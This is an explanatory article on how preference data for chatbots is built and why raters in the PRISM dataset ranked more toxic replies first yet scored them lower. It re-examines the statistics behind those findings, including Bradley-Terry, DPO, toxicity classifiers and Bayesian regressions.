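# Why human raters sometimes prefer toxic AI replies in controversial conversations, and what that means for preference data

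## How preference data is made and what counts as a toxic reply

Chatbot developers train their language models partly on preference data, which are records of which of several model replies to the same prompt a person chose or scored higher. This person, called the rater, may be a paid annotator, a study participant or a user who votes while chatting. In some datasets, raters chose the ruder or more offensive reply surprisingly often, mostly when the subject was controversial or the user had been hostile first. In others, they usually preferred a less offensive reply. A model trained on choices that favor rude replies may learn to be rude in the same situations, so researchers want to know how widespread the pattern is and whether raters wanted the rudeness itself.

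In an invented example, a city has raised its parking charges, and a user tells a chatbot that the charges are daylight robbery and that only fools could have voted for them. The chatbot produces two replies. The first agrees that the council couldn't run a lemonade stand, then calculates what the charges will cost a commuter over a year. The second says that parking policy involves trade-offs and that opinions differ. The user, who is also the rater, chooses the first.

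The developer records the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply, but not the reason for the choice. A rater who chose a toxic reply may have enjoyed the jibe, or may have tolerated it because the other reply contained nothing useful.

### From a choice to a training pair

The basic case for preference data, as Lambert explains in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that most people can tell a better reply from a worse one, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good reply. Professional workforces produce most of the data for the best-known models, but ordinary users also contribute. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal.

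Collection methods differ in how much detail raters give. Some interfaces offer a scale between two replies, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Others have raters score each reply on its own. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people in many countries and 21 language models, participants scored two to four replies on a 100-point slider, and the conversation continued with the model whose reply scored highest. Developers discard most of this detail before training. Lambert notes that they commonly reduce graded comparisons to a binary signal, and that one simple way to turn scores into pairs is to match the top-scoring reply with a randomly drawn lower-scoring one.

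A pair with scores of 95 and 20 therefore looks the same in training as a pair with scores of 35 and 30. "Chosen" means only that a reply beat the alternatives on the screen, so a poor reply can be chosen if the others are worse. The difference between a reply's rank and its score matters for toxic replies. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) found that more toxic replies in PRISM got the highest score for their prompt more often, but scored lower on average.

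### Reward models, the Bradley-Terry formula and DPO

To learn from pairs, a developer needs a rule that connects the quality of two replies to the chance that a rater picks one of them. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two replies, which measure how much raters like them. Suppose the sharp reply about parking has a reward of 1.5 and the hedging reply 0.5. The difference is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability is about 1/1.37, or 0.73. Out of 100 raters, about 73 should pick the sharp reply. A difference of 2 would raise that number to about 88, and a difference of 0 would split the raters evenly.

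The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of −8.5 and −9.5 would give the same figure of 73 raters. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show more generally that two sets of rewards imply the same choices if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A developer therefore cannot tell from choices between replies to a single prompt whether both replies were bad.

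A reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and a reply into a single number. The developer adjusts the model to make the raters' choices in the data as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's actual choice. In the parking case, the penalty is about 0.31. If the two rewards were swapped, it would be about 1.31, and training would push them back toward the order that matches the rater's choice. The developer then trains the chatbot with reinforcement learning. The chatbot generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, while a second penalty keeps the chatbot from moving too far from its starting point.

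Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. It treats the chatbot's own probabilities as rewards:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / πref(y | x) )

In this expression, x is the prompt, y is the reply, π is the chatbot in training, and πref is a frozen copy of it from before training. β sets how strongly the method limits how far π moves from πref. (The full derivation adds a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.) At the start the two models are identical, so every reward is 0 and the Bradley-Terry formula gives each reply a 50% chance of being preferred. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The steps are larger for pairs the chatbot currently ranks in the wrong order.

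Neither method has a way to single out insults. If raters keep preferring sharp replies to hedging ones, the reward rises for whatever tends to distinguish the preferred replies, which might be the jibe, the agreement with the user or the useful arithmetic. Both methods also lose most of the information about disagreement among raters, because an even split between people who love the sharp reply and people who hate it produces the same difference of 0 as general indifference.

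### Two measures of toxicity

Any claim that raters prefer toxic replies depends on who or what marked the replies as toxic. Much of the research relies on Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has run since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave ...". The service scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), a study of toxic tweets, interprets the score as roughly the probability that a randomly chosen user would call the text toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) objects that Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial dataset that was half toxic, so they don't match any real-world frequency. On this account, a score of 0.6 reflects the model's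 confidence under that assumed even split, not the share of readers who would object or the severity of the offence.

The definition fits awkwardly with preference data because it ties toxicity to people leaving a discussion, whereas a rater who picks a toxic reply has stayed and rewarded it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's annotation scheme was looser than its public definition: annotators could label a comment toxic for rudeness alone, or for its likely effect alone. A reply can therefore count as toxic and still please the person who reads it. Perspective also scores each text without its context, so the jibe about the lemonade stand gets the same score whether the user had ranted or asked politely. It scores only the first 501 characters, so most of a long chatbot reply is not scored.

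OpenAI's moderation model, the main alternative to Perspective, uses 13 categories under the headings of harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence (OpenAI, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026). Harassment and hate overlap with Perspective's idea of toxicity, but no category covers plain rudeness or unreasonableness. The model flags a text if any one category applies (OpenAI, *Moderations*). A polite explanation of how to shoplift falls under the illicit category, and a tender love scene may fall under the sexual one, even if neither is rude to anyone. A sneer at the user's intelligence might score high on Perspective but not count as harassment.

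Two collections of real chatbot conversations show how much the results of such tools differ. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gathered about a million conversations with ChatGPT, and *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five services had shared publicly. Both studies compared OpenAI's classifier with Detoxify, an open classifier that reflects Jigsaw's notion of toxicity because it was trained on Jigsaw's data.

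| Share of messages flagged as toxic | Detoxify | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, user messages | 8.12% | 6.05% |
| Zhao and colleagues, chatbot replies | 3.91% | 5.18% |
| Yan and colleagues, user messages | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Yan and colleagues, chatbot replies | 1.6% | 3.2% |

In the ShareChat data, the tools disagree even on whether people or chatbots are more toxic. In WildChat, at least one tool flagged 6.58% of chatbot replies, but both flagged only 2.50%. When Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged, most of the messages they checked did contain toxic material. Much of the gap probably comes from sexual content, which made up 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's model flagged. The two kinds of measure agree more closely on ordinary tweets, for which *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* reports a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective and Detoxify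 and 0.72 between Perspective and OpenAI's model.

Results from the two measures should therefore not be combined. Kyrychenko and colleagues' analysis of PRISM used Perspective. *EvalTree* (2025), which examined votes on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, used OpenAI's model. In those votes, the non-toxic alternative was often a refusal, a reply in which the chatbot declines to do what the user asked. A finding that voters prefer a sexual story to a refusal has little bearing on whether they like being insulted.

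Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped accepting usage requests after February and offers no help with migration. Perspective's scores have also shifted over time because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which rescoring a well-known set of test prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. After the shutdown, researchers won't be able to rescore text with Perspective, and new studies will have to use other tools.

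Large language models are the likely successors, but they make their own errors. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 label news comments that human raters considered non-toxic. The model wrongly flagged as toxic 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. The bias also appeared on Reddit and Wikipedia talk pages, but not in the chatbot dialogues they tested.

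### Controversy, provocation and toxicity

The parking example combines three things that can occur separately. The subject is controversial, meaning that people dispute it. The user's message is a provocation because its wording is hostile. The chosen reply is toxic, at least by Perspective's definition. A user could instead ask about parking charges civilly and receive a sneer, or swear at a chatbot about an uncontroversial subject, such as a spreadsheet formula, and receive a patient answer.

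Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, measured how closely controversy and toxicity are related on Reddit. They took 1.44 million posts, each with five to ten comments, from 50 forums. They estimated how controversial each post was, using a model trained on Wikipedia topics that annotators had rated by whether people would argue about them. They also scored the toxicity of each post and its comments.

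About 8% of the posts were toxic, and 53% drew at least one toxic comment. Only 6% were toxic and also drew a toxic comment, so most posts that drew toxic comments were not toxic themselves. Still, by these rounded figures, roughly three quarters of toxic posts drew a toxic comment, compared with about half of the other posts. Across all posts, a post's own toxicity correlated only weakly (0.26) with the average toxicity of its comments. Controversy had a correlation of 0.48 with a model's prediction of comment toxicity, which led Seckin and colleagues to call it the stronger predictor. The two correlations are not quite comparable, because the 0.26 is based on the comments people actually wrote.

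With a correlation of 0.48, controversial posts can still attract civil argument. Posts about student loan forgiveness, marijuana, climate change and health insurance tended to be controversial but attract relatively little toxicity. Posts about abortion, the January 6 riot and LGBTQ+ rights attracted much more. Wording also mattered within a subject. One post asked whether a limit of around 15 weeks on abortion would be a reasonable compromise. It ranked at the 96th percentile for controversy but only the 39th for attracting toxicity. Another post, which accused Kamala Harris of urging Christians to support the killing of the unborn, ranked at the 91st percentile for controversy and the 99th for attracting toxicity.

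Seckin and colleagues scored toxicity with OpenAI's model, after removing its violence category and one of its self-harm categories to bring it closer to measuring ordinary rudeness. They tested the trimmed model on 350 comments that they had labelled by hand under Perspective's definition. Given one toxic and one non-toxic comment, it scored the toxic one higher 91% of the time, compared with 87% for Perspective. Unlike the default flag, a carefully adjusted version of OpenAI's model can therefore measure something close to what Perspective measures.

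All of this concerns people replying to other people, so it is at most indirect evidence about which chatbot reply a rater would choose. There is also evidence of a link between provocation and toxic replies in chatbots. Yan and colleagues found that, on each of the five services they studied, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic chatbot replies, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. These correlations are moderate, and may partly reflect users who requested and received sexual or violent material.

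PRISM separates controversy from toxicity more cleanly. Before each conversation, participants chose whether it would deal with a subject they considered controversial, and Kyrychenko and colleagues scored the opening message and the replies separately for toxicity. A conversation could therefore count as controversial even if no message in it was hostile.

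## The PRISM study: toxic replies ranked first in controversial conversations

PRISM records a score for every reply, the type of conversation and an ID for each rater, so researchers can check in which types of conversation toxic replies tend to score highest.

### Who took part and what they did

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The British and American groups roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity, but the whole sample leaned white, Western and educated. Between November 22 and December 22, 2023, participants earned £9 an hour for a survey and a series of chatbot conversations, which together took about 70 minutes. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good reply because they wanted each person's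 own opinion.

Participants were asked to have six conversations, two of each of three types. In an unguided conversation, they could talk about anything. A values-guided conversation covered something important to them, such as work, religion, family or politics. A controversy-guided conversation covered a topic people would disagree about in their community, culture or country. The instructions affected what people discussed. Abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict came up more in controversy-guided conversations. Relationships, job searches and religion came up more in values-guided ones, and recipes, travel and popular culture in unguided ones. But the types overlapped, since a participant could discuss a disputed political question in a values-guided conversation, and climate change was not associated with any one type.

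Each participant typed an opening message, which the interface sent to four models drawn at random from 21. If a model failed or took more than 30 seconds, the participant saw fewer replies. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the numerical score. The top-scoring model then supplied two replies to each later message. Kirk and colleagues collected 68,371 scored replies from 8,011 conversations.

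Participants scored replies rather than naming a winner, so the first-place reply in PRISM is the one with the highest score for its prompt. The participant then had to exchange at least one more message with the winning model. Kirk and colleagues concede that some participants may have favored an offensive model because it was more interesting to talk to. When replies tied, the interface picked a winner at random. Ties may have been fairly common, since many sliders ended up at the midpoint or at either end of the scale.

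The 21 models included versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, along with smaller open models such as Zephyr and Falcon. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later experiment with personalised models, notes that these were frontier models in 2023. The results describe how people reacted to rude replies from that generation, and current models may be rude in different ways. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep replies to about 50 words, but the mean was 89 and the median 71. At about six characters a word, most replies would fit within the 501 characters that Perspective reads, so its cut-off matters less here than with longer chatbot replies.

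Strongly toxic replies were rare. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 162 of the 68,371 replies (about 0.24%), mostly for harassment, and 1.7% of the participants' messages. Kirk and colleagues warn that the tool may miss a lot, and it does not test for plain rudeness. Even so, any analysis of toxicity in PRISM has to rely mainly on small differences between mild replies.

The winning replies also seem to have been mostly mild. In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer 200 PRISM prompts. They used six Perspective categories to compare each new answer with the participant's highest-scored reply. Putting a safety instruction and a few examples before the prompt shrank the gap between the two by 47%, largely because the model's language became safer in general. If the participants' favorites had typically been toxic, safer language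 would have widened the gap.

### How the analysis worked

Kyrychenko and colleagues analysed 7,960 English-language conversations by 1,394 of the participants. Of these, 3,093 were unguided, 2,440 values-guided and 2,427 controversy-guided. Besides the toxicity scores, they obtained Perspective's scores for what Jigsaw calls bridging attributes, which are features of language that may help people talk constructively across divides. The attributes are affinity, compassion, curiosity, nuance, personal stories, reasoning and respect. Reasoning and nuance scores had a correlation of about 0.9, so the researchers multiplied them into a single predictor.

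They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting an outcome that either happens or does not. Here the outcome was whether a reply took first place. In simplified form, the model is:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = baseline + b₁ · toxicity + b₂ · (reasoning × nuance) + …

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that a reply ranks first, where p is the probability that it does. If b₁ is positive, a more toxic reply has better odds of ranking first than a less toxic one with the same scores on every other attribute.

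The regression was also a mixed-effects model, which allowed for differences between conversations, participants and chatbots. Without that allowance, a popular chatbot that happened to be blunt could make bluntness look attractive. Kirk and colleagues had found that a chatbot's ranking depended on the subject. Zephyr ranked high in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Kyrychenko and colleagues fitted one regression to all the data and a separate one to each type of conversation, and the separate regressions could account for such shifts. Allowing for differences between chatbots also made the regression much better at predicting the data.

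They used Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each coefficient. Their software represented each range with 4,000 random draws. The estimates below are the averages of those draws, and the estimated errors, in brackets, measure how widely the draws vary.

| Conversations | Toxicity | Reasoning × nuance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.729 (0.285) | 1.036 (0.090) |
| Unguided | 0.225 (0.592) | 0.766 (0.133) |
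| Values-guided | 0.726 (0.675) | 1.304 (0.192) |
| Controversy-guided | 0.914 (0.392) | 1.453 (0.181) |

All four toxicity estimates are positive, but two have errors nearly as large as the estimate or larger. Only the estimates for all conversations and for controversial ones met Kyrychenko and colleagues' threshold for significance. In the same data, more toxic replies received lower absolute scores.

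### The size of the effect

In controversial conversations, a coefficient of 0.914 means that the odds of ranking first are exp(0.914), or 2.49, times as high for a reply with a toxicity score of 1 as for an otherwise similar reply with a score of 0, an increase of 149%. Kyrychenko and colleagues divided this increase by ten and reported that a 10% rise in toxicity improves the odds by 14.94%.

The shortcut overstates the effect, because successive changes in odds multiply rather than add. Ten rises of 14.94% would multiply the odds by about 4.0, not by 2.49. The right figure for a rise of 0.1 in the toxicity score is exp(0.0914) − 1, or 9.6%. The same correction reduces the published figure from 10.73% to 7.6% for all conversations, and from 32.76% to 15.6% for reasoning and nuance in controversial conversations.

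Changes in odds sound larger than the corresponding changes in probability. If a rater sees four equally attractive replies, each has a 25% chance of being ranked first. Raising the toxicity score of one reply by 0.1 increases its chance to 26.8%. Raising it by 0.5 increases the chance to 34.5%, but a gap that large between replies was probably unusual in PRISM. An effect of this size hardly matters for a single pair of replies, but a model trained on many thousands of pairs could still learn it.

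In controversial conversations, reasoning and nuance predicted first place much more strongly than toxicity did. The coefficient for reasoning and nuance is 1.453, about 1.6 times the one for toxicity. This ratio understates the difference because the coefficients compare a score of 0 with a score of 1, and PRISM replies varied less in toxicity than in reasoning. Dividing each coefficient by its error roughly accounts for how much the replies actually varied. The result is 8.0 for reasoning and nuance and 2.3 for toxicity, a ratio of about three and a half.

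### The interval and the Bayes factor

Kyrychenko and colleagues give a 95% credible interval of 0.268 to 1.555 for the toxicity coefficient in controversial conversations. If the model is right, a 95% credible interval should have a 95% chance of containing the true coefficient. The estimate has an error of 0.392, so the interval should extend about 1.96 errors on each side, from roughly 0.15 to 1.68. The published interval extends only about 1.64 errors on each side, which is the width of a 90% interval.

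The likely cause is a default setting in brms, the statistics package they used. For one-sided tests, which check for an effect in only one direction, brms prints 90% intervals. The sample output in *Testing hypotheses*, part of an online statistics textbook, includes a note saying this. The mislabelling does not overturn the result, since the wider interval still excludes zero, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain. A rise of 0.1 in the toxicity score might improve the odds by as little as 1.5% or as much as 18%.

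A Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favor one hypothesis over another. The Bayes factor of 124 comes from a one-sided test, which compares a positive effect with a negative one, according to the brms documentation's *Non-Linear Hypothesis Testing* page. Many readers would instead assume that the alternative was no effect. Of the 4,000 draws for the controversial conversations, 3,968 must have been above zero and 32 below, which gives the ratio of 124.

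*Testing hypotheses* adds that this ratio equals a Bayes factor only if the prior, the assumptions made before seeing the data, gave the two hypotheses equal weight. Kyrychenko and colleagues met this condition by using a prior centred on zero. The ratio is therefore valid as the odds that the effect is positive rather than negative, but it does not measure the evidence against an effect of zero.

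Comparing the estimate with zero gives weaker evidence, and its strength depends on which effects one considered plausible beforehand. If one expected coefficients to follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the published estimate and error would favor an effect over no effect by about 4 to 1. That is some evidence, but far below the Bayes factor of 100 above which Kyrychenko and colleagues call evidence "definitive" or "extreme".

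The result also passed their threshold only narrowly. With 4,000 draws, a coefficient passes if at most 39 fall on the wrong side of zero, and this one had 32. Because the draws are random, another run on the same data could have produced 40. The brms documentation argues strongly against using arbitrary cut-offs to decide whether an effect exists.

Kyrychenko and colleagues ran 28 tests on first place alone, covering seven attributes in four sets of conversations, so it is not very surprising that one narrowly passed. They also called the positive toxicity result surprising, although they tested for a positive effect. They may have chosen the direction after seeing the estimate, which would make the threshold easier to pass. The data give fairly good evidence that toxicity and first place were associated in controversial conversations, but much weaker evidence about how strongly.

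### Whether controversy makes the difference

Kyrychenko and colleagues report that toxicity predicted a first-place ranking in controversial conversations but not in unguided or values-guided ones. This doesn't show that controversy changes what raters want, because toxicity may also have an effect in the other two types of conversation that the data were too limited to detect.

Comparing toxicity's effect in the two types of conversation requires testing the difference between the coefficients. The controversial estimate exceeds the unguided one by 0.914 − 0.225, or 0.69. If we treat the estimates as independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.392² + 0.592², or 0.71. The difference is slightly smaller than its standard error, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.70 to 2.08. The true effect of toxicity could therefore be much larger in controversial conversations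 than in unguided ones, about the same, or smaller. The estimates are not fully independent, because the same people and chatbots appear in both sets, but accounting for this is unlikely to change the conclusion.

The values-guided conversations give even less reason to think that controversy plays a special role. Their coefficient of 0.726 is close to the controversial one and almost identical to the one for all conversations. It missed the threshold because its error is 0.675. The three estimates differ by less than chance would typically produce, so the same modest effect in every kind of conversation would fit the data well.

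The coefficient for reasoning and nuance is 0.69 higher in controversial conversations than in unguided ones, and the error of that difference is 0.22. The data therefore support the claim that good reasoning matters more to raters when the subject is controversial. The difference for toxicity is also 0.69, but its error is more than three times as large, so the evidence for it is less clear.

The controversial conversations gave a more precise toxicity estimate than the unguided ones, despite being fewer, probably because their replies varied more in toxicity. If every reply to a set of recipe requests had a toxicity score between 0.01 and 0.03, the data would show almost nothing about how a score of 0.4 affects a reply's chance of winning. The same number of conversations about abortion, where replies might range from 0.02 to 0.4, would show much more.

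The published errors give a rough estimate of this difference in spread. An effect's error is inversely proportional to the spread of the scores and to the square root of the sample size. The error for unguided conversations is 1.51 times the error for controversial ones, even though the unguided sample is 1.27 times as large. Toxicity scores would therefore have to be about 1.7 times as spread out in controversial conversations as in unguided ones. The comparison with values-guided conversations also gives about 1.7. These figures refer only to the variation in toxicity that the other predictors do not account for.

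Because of the wider spread, the controversial conversations also have more influence on the overall result. They make up 30% of the conversations, but weighting each type by the precision of its estimate gives them about 56% of the total weight. The figure of 0.729 for all conversations is therefore not separate confirmation of the result for controversial ones, since more than half the information behind it comes from them.

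Controversy could still matter a great deal in practice, even if raters' attitude to toxicity were the same on every subject. If replies on controversial subjects differ more in toxicity, the preference data will contain more choices in which toxicity plays a part. A direct test of whether raters' attitude changes would put all the conversations into one regression and let the toxicity coefficient vary by conversation type. That test would need many more toxic replies in recipe and travel conversations than PRISM is likely to contain.

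### Replies that differ in more than toxicity

PRISM's participants compared replies from different models, and toxicity was not assigned at random. A reply with a higher toxicity score could therefore also differ from the others in how directly it answered, whose side it took or which words the subject required. The regression could adjust only for differences that the other Perspective scores captured. An experiment could isolate the effect of rudeness by showing raters the same reply with or without a jibe, chosen at random.

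Refusals are one difference that those scores capture poorly. Kirk and colleagues found that refusing substantially lowered a reply's score, while disclaiming personal opinions lowered it less. Refusals are usually polite, so when one loses to a blunt answer, the regression may attribute the result to toxicity even though the rater preferred the blunt answer for its content. Adjusting for each chatbot's general popularity does not remove this problem, because the same chatbot may refuse one request and answer another.

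The classifier could also create part of the association. Diaconescu and colleagues warn that Perspective is sensitive to words for social groups, dialect and context. A civil reply that discusses Islam or homosexuality in detail may therefore get a higher toxicity score than an evasive one that avoids those words. If raters prefer the detailed reply, the data will show a preference for higher toxicity scores even though neither reply was rude.

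The toxicity coefficient describes an unusual case in which toxicity rises but the reasoning, nuance and respect scores stay the same. Perspective defines reasoning as making specific or well-reasoned points "without disrespect or provocation", so a reply that becomes ruder will tend to score lower on reasoning too. If a reply in a controversial conversation gains 0.1 in toxicity and loses 0.1 in the combined score for reasoning and nuance, its odds of ranking first fall by about 5%, according to the published coefficients.

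This may help to explain why another analysis of the same dataset gives a different impression. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between competing replies instead of starting with a list of attributes. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that finds a limited number of recurring patterns in complex data. A language model then described each pattern in words, and the researchers measured how much each one changed a reply's chance of being chosen, adjusting only for length.

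In PRISM, a neutral, formal tone that avoided inflammatory or partisan language raised a reply's win rate by 9 percentage points. Asserting definitive opinions lowered it by 8 points, and declining to express personal opinions on controversial topics lowered it by 14. Raters also tended to reject informality and jokes. They seem to have liked measured replies that addressed the subject and disliked evasion and dogmatism, which does not suggest a general taste for abuse.

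The two analyses do not strictly contradict each other. Movva and colleagues did not adjust for reasoning or respect, so their figure for a neutral tone also reflects whatever else usually accompanies that tone. Kyrychenko and colleagues tried to separate toxicity from these other traits. The first approach is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether ordinary measured replies win in PRISM. Finding out whether toxicity itself has any appeal requires something like the second, despite its problems. Movva and colleagues also point out that a model can learn a pattern in training even if that pattern did not cause raters' choices.

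The published effect may also be too small because the regression treated each reply as a separate case, whereas raters chose among the replies to one prompt. Each prompt has one winner, whether its replies are all mild or all fairly toxic, so differences in toxicity between prompts contain no information about what raters preferred. Mixing them with differences between competing replies probably pulls the coefficient toward zero. Random tie-breaks would have a similar effect. A model that compared only the replies shown together, as the Bradley-Terry formula does for pairs, would exclude the differences between prompts, but it still couldn't separate the effect of toxicity from the effect of whatever accompanies it.

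After each conversation, participants rated how well the winning model had done on qualities such as fluency, factuality and safety, and how much each quality had mattered to their choice. The two ratings were strongly correlated for most qualities but much less so for safety, which led Kirk and colleagues to suggest that being safer may do little to get a model chosen. Raters who gave little weight to safety might have overlooked a rude remark in a good answer. The ratings don't test this directly, because safety covers much more than politeness and participants rated the model's first reply as a whole.

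Finally, a single coefficient averages over people who may want different things. The positive average in controversial conversations could come from a mild preference for toxic replies among most raters or a strong one among a few. Diaconescu and colleagues tried to estimate each PRISM participant's sensitivity to toxicity and found wide variation. They averaged the Perspective scores of the replies a participant had seen, giving more weight to those the participant disliked. This measure is crude because someone who gave every reply 50 points would get a sensitivity equal to the average toxicity of the replies they saw, and would seem more sensitive if they happened to be shown more toxic ones. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may reflect exposure to toxic text or bias in the classifier as much as real sensitivity.

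## The PRISM study: lower scores for toxic replies, and users who were toxic first

More toxic replies ranked first more often in PRISM but received lower scores. Kyrychenko and colleagues estimated the effect on scores with a second set of regressions, which had the same predictors as the first but used the natural logarithm of the score as the outcome:

log(score) = baseline + b₁ · toxicity + b₂ · (reasoning × nuance) + …

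A coefficient in this equation multiplies the score. For all conversations the toxicity coefficient is −0.659, and exp(−0.659) is 0.52, so a reply with a toxicity score of 1 gets about half the score of an otherwise similar reply with a toxicity score of 0. A rise of 0.1 lowers the score by 6.4%, or about four points for a reply at PRISM's average of 65. (The published figure of 4.83% uses the same divide-by-ten shortcut as the first-place results, which here understates the effect.)

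| Conversations | Toxicity coefficient (error) | Change in score for a rise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.659 (0.123) | −6.4% |
| Unguided | −0.123 (0.251) | −1.2% |
| Values-guided | −0.243 (0.263) | −2.4% |
| Controversy-guided | −0.655 (0.189) | −6.3% |

The evidence for lower scores is stronger than the evidence for more first places. Across all conversations, the score coefficient is 5.4 times its error, compared with 2.6 times for first place. It is again unclear whether controversy matters, because the controversial and unguided coefficients differ by 0.53, with an error of about 0.31.

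Like toxic replies, replies that showed curiosity, for instance by asking follow-up questions, ranked first more often but scored lower. Kyrychenko and colleagues suspect that training on pairs misses important details because it simplifies what raters said.

Both results come from the same slider scores, so the raters did not contradict themselves. The results can both be true in at least two ways.

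### Divided reactions

Suppose a prompt gets one toxic reply and three civil ones, and every rater gives the civil replies 70. Half the raters enjoy the toxic reply and give it 90, and the other half give it 10. The toxic reply ranks first half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, but its average score is 50. When it loses, the civil replies tie and the interface picks one at random, so each civil reply wins only one time in six despite its higher average.

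Some people may like toxic replies more than others do, or the same person's reaction may vary from one conversation to the next. Someone might enjoy a jibe at a politician they dislike but resent one at a politician they support.

PRISM contains little direct evidence of such splits, because two participants rarely saw the same reply. Kirk and colleagues found only 40 cases in which at least two people had rated an identical reply to an identical message, and many of these were greetings. In these cases, the highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. Eight people's scores for a standard offer of help in reply to "hello" ranged from 21 to 100. But when one participant received two or three identical replies to the same message, the scores differed by 5.8 points on average, and usually by one point or less. Large disagreements are common in PRISM, but they also occur when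 nobody has been rude, and may partly reflect differences in how people use the slider.

### Low scores throughout heated conversations

Toxic replies could also score lower on average without raters disagreeing about them, if they mostly occur in conversations where every reply scores badly. Suppose four civil replies in a conversation about recipes get 80 each. In a heated conversation about immigration, a toxic reply gets 40 and three civil replies get 30 each. The rater dislikes the toxic reply least and so prefers it, but its score is still below 59, the average for the seven civil replies across both conversations.

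Refusals may follow this pattern. Kirk and colleagues estimate that refusing lowered a reply's score by about 9 points. But in the 9% of conversations where at least one model refused, participants chose a model that had not refused only 73% of the time. A random choice among four replies, one of them a refusal, would avoid the refusal 75% of the time. The true chance level is somewhat lower because some of these conversations had several refusals or fewer than four replies. Even so, participants seem to have avoided refusals only slightly more often than chance would predict. A likely reason is that the other replies in those conversations also scored poorly.

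The regression partly guards against this problem by giving each conversation its own baseline. But it assumes that the baselines are unrelated to toxicity, which is false if heated conversations have both lower scores and more toxic replies. In the values-guided and controversial regressions, the software had trouble estimating how much the conversation baselines varied. Kyrychenko and colleagues therefore repeated these regressions with baselines for participants only and got similar results. This suggests that the estimation trouble did not distort the original results, but the repeated regressions do not adjust for heated conversations.

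The average of the score coefficients for the three conversation types, weighted by precision, is about −0.41. The regression on all conversations together gives a considerably larger penalty, −0.659. This could happen if the types of conversation with more toxic replies also had lower scores in general. Such differences matter much less for first place, where the weighted average is 0.71, almost the same as the pooled estimate of 0.729.

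### What logarithms do to very low scores

On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1 to 10 is as large as the step from 10 to 100, so very low scores pull the average down far more than they would on an ordinary scale. In the example of divided reactions, the toxic reply's scores of 90 and 10 average 50, but averaging their logarithms gives the equivalent of a score of 30.

Taking logarithms can even make toxicity appear to lower scores when toxic replies have the higher average. Suppose that half the raters give a toxic reply 100 and half give it 45, while civil replies always get 70. The toxic reply has the higher ordinary average, at 72.5, but the average of its logarithms corresponds to 67, so the regression would show a negative effect of toxicity. Taking logarithms does not change which reply each rater puts first, because it preserves the order of the scores.

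A small group of harsh raters could produce a coefficient as large as the published one. Suppose civil replies get 65, and 84% of raters also give a highly toxic reply 65. The other 16% move the slider to the "Terrible" end, which records a 1. The ordinary average falls by 16%, to about 55. The average logarithm of the scores falls by 0.67, which would appear in the regression as a drop of nearly half.

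PRISM has many such scores, since participants often moved the slider all the way to one end. Some people use the ends of a scale much more than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, the share of scores at either end of a five-point scale ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. A score of 1 also doesn't always mean that the reply caused offence, since one PRISM participant gave it to two replies that consisted only of a question mark.

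In all their score regressions, Kyrychenko and colleagues used log scores, so their result strictly concerns the average log score. The average score itself probably falls too, but perhaps by much less.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A researcher could use the PRISM data to compare each toxic reply only with the other replies to the same message. If the low scores come from heated conversations, toxic replies should score about as well as the others, or slightly better. If reactions are divided, toxic replies should still score lower on average, but they should come both first and last unusually often. The toxic reply comes last half the time in the divided example above, but never in the immigration example.

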